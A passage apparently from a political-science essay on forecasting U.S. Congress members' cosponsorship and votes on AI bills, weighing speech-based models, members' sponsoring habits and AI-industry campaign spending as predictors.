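Only the first two members' statements match their bills. The five members are not a random sample, and Barr made his statement more than a year after his bill, so the statement couldn't have predicted the bill.

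*Disentangling Active and Passive Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Russo, Gote and colleagues, 2022) offers a better design, though it covers cosponsorship in general. Russo and colleagues collected more than 50,000 bills and 120,000 floor speeches from 2011 to 2018, and separated members who signed a bill when its sponsor introduced it from those who signed later. They trained a model to represent each member by the content of their speeches, the bills they signed and the colleagues they mentioned. Early signers' representations were closer to the sponsor's, and late signers' were closer to the bill's. Russo and colleagues conclude that early signers mainly back a colleague, while late signers mainly back the bill's content.

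The program was trained on the first 60% of each Congress and tested on the last 20%, so it had to forecast whether a cosponsor would sign early or late. Members' ideology scores and the bill's topic gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.75. Replacing those two with the text of speeches and bills gave 0.84, and the full program reached 0.88. The gain suggests that words help with prediction, though part of it comes from the text of the bills. The program only looked at members who had signed, so the results show that speeches help predict when members sign, not whether they do.

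An AI study should focus on members who sign bills late, because if frames reflect what members think about AI, they should predict late signatures better than early ones. Researchers also have to allow for members' usual habits. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) compares four of the House's most active sponsors in 2023 and 2024. Eleanor Holmes Norton mostly introduced bills alone or with a few cosponsors, while Joe Neguse and Claudia Tenney used a wider range of group sizes. Andy Biggs introduced nearly all of his bills within a few days, when he and five colleagues filed more than 500 bills to cut spending. A sensible measure would compare how often a member signs AI bills with how often the same member signs bills on other subjects.

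### Campaign money as a rival predictor

Campaign money could predict AI votes where party doesn't, because it varies among members of the same party. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry's spending on the 2026 election "obviously affects members of Congress". No published study appears to have compared spending by AI-funded political committees with members' AI votes, so West's claim remains an informed opinion.

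The votes in the table offer little support for the idea that donations explain votes. Senators surely received different amounts from technology companies before July 2025, but 99 of them voted to remove a provision that the industry's allies had promoted, so differences in donations can't explain that vote. It isn't obvious which way AI money should have pushed members on the September bill, since large technology companies had already signed the voluntary pledge on which the bill was based. Business and labor groups both praised the energy bill, according to Blum, while Oil Change International, an environmental group, called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry", according to Edwards. A Democrat with donations from unions and technology companies would have had two financial reasons to vote yes, but most House Democrats voted no.

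The effect of money on votes is also hard to measure. Donors give to members who already agree with them, so a link between donations and votes may not show that the money changed any votes. Political committees that can raise unlimited sums can't give that money to candidates, so they buy their own advertisements for or against them. Adding up the donations each member received would miss this spending, and would also miss members who received nothing but changed their position after watching a committee attack a colleague.

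A researcher could total the spending for and against each member up to the date of the vote and add it to the model before the frame term, since spending and frames may contain the same information. Suppose adding frames to a model with party and ideology reduced the errors on the House energy vote from 57 to 50, but adding them to a model that also included spending reduced the errors only from 51 to 50. Frames would still be useful for forecasting, because newsletters are free to read and reveal positions early, but campaign finance reports would contain nearly all the same information.
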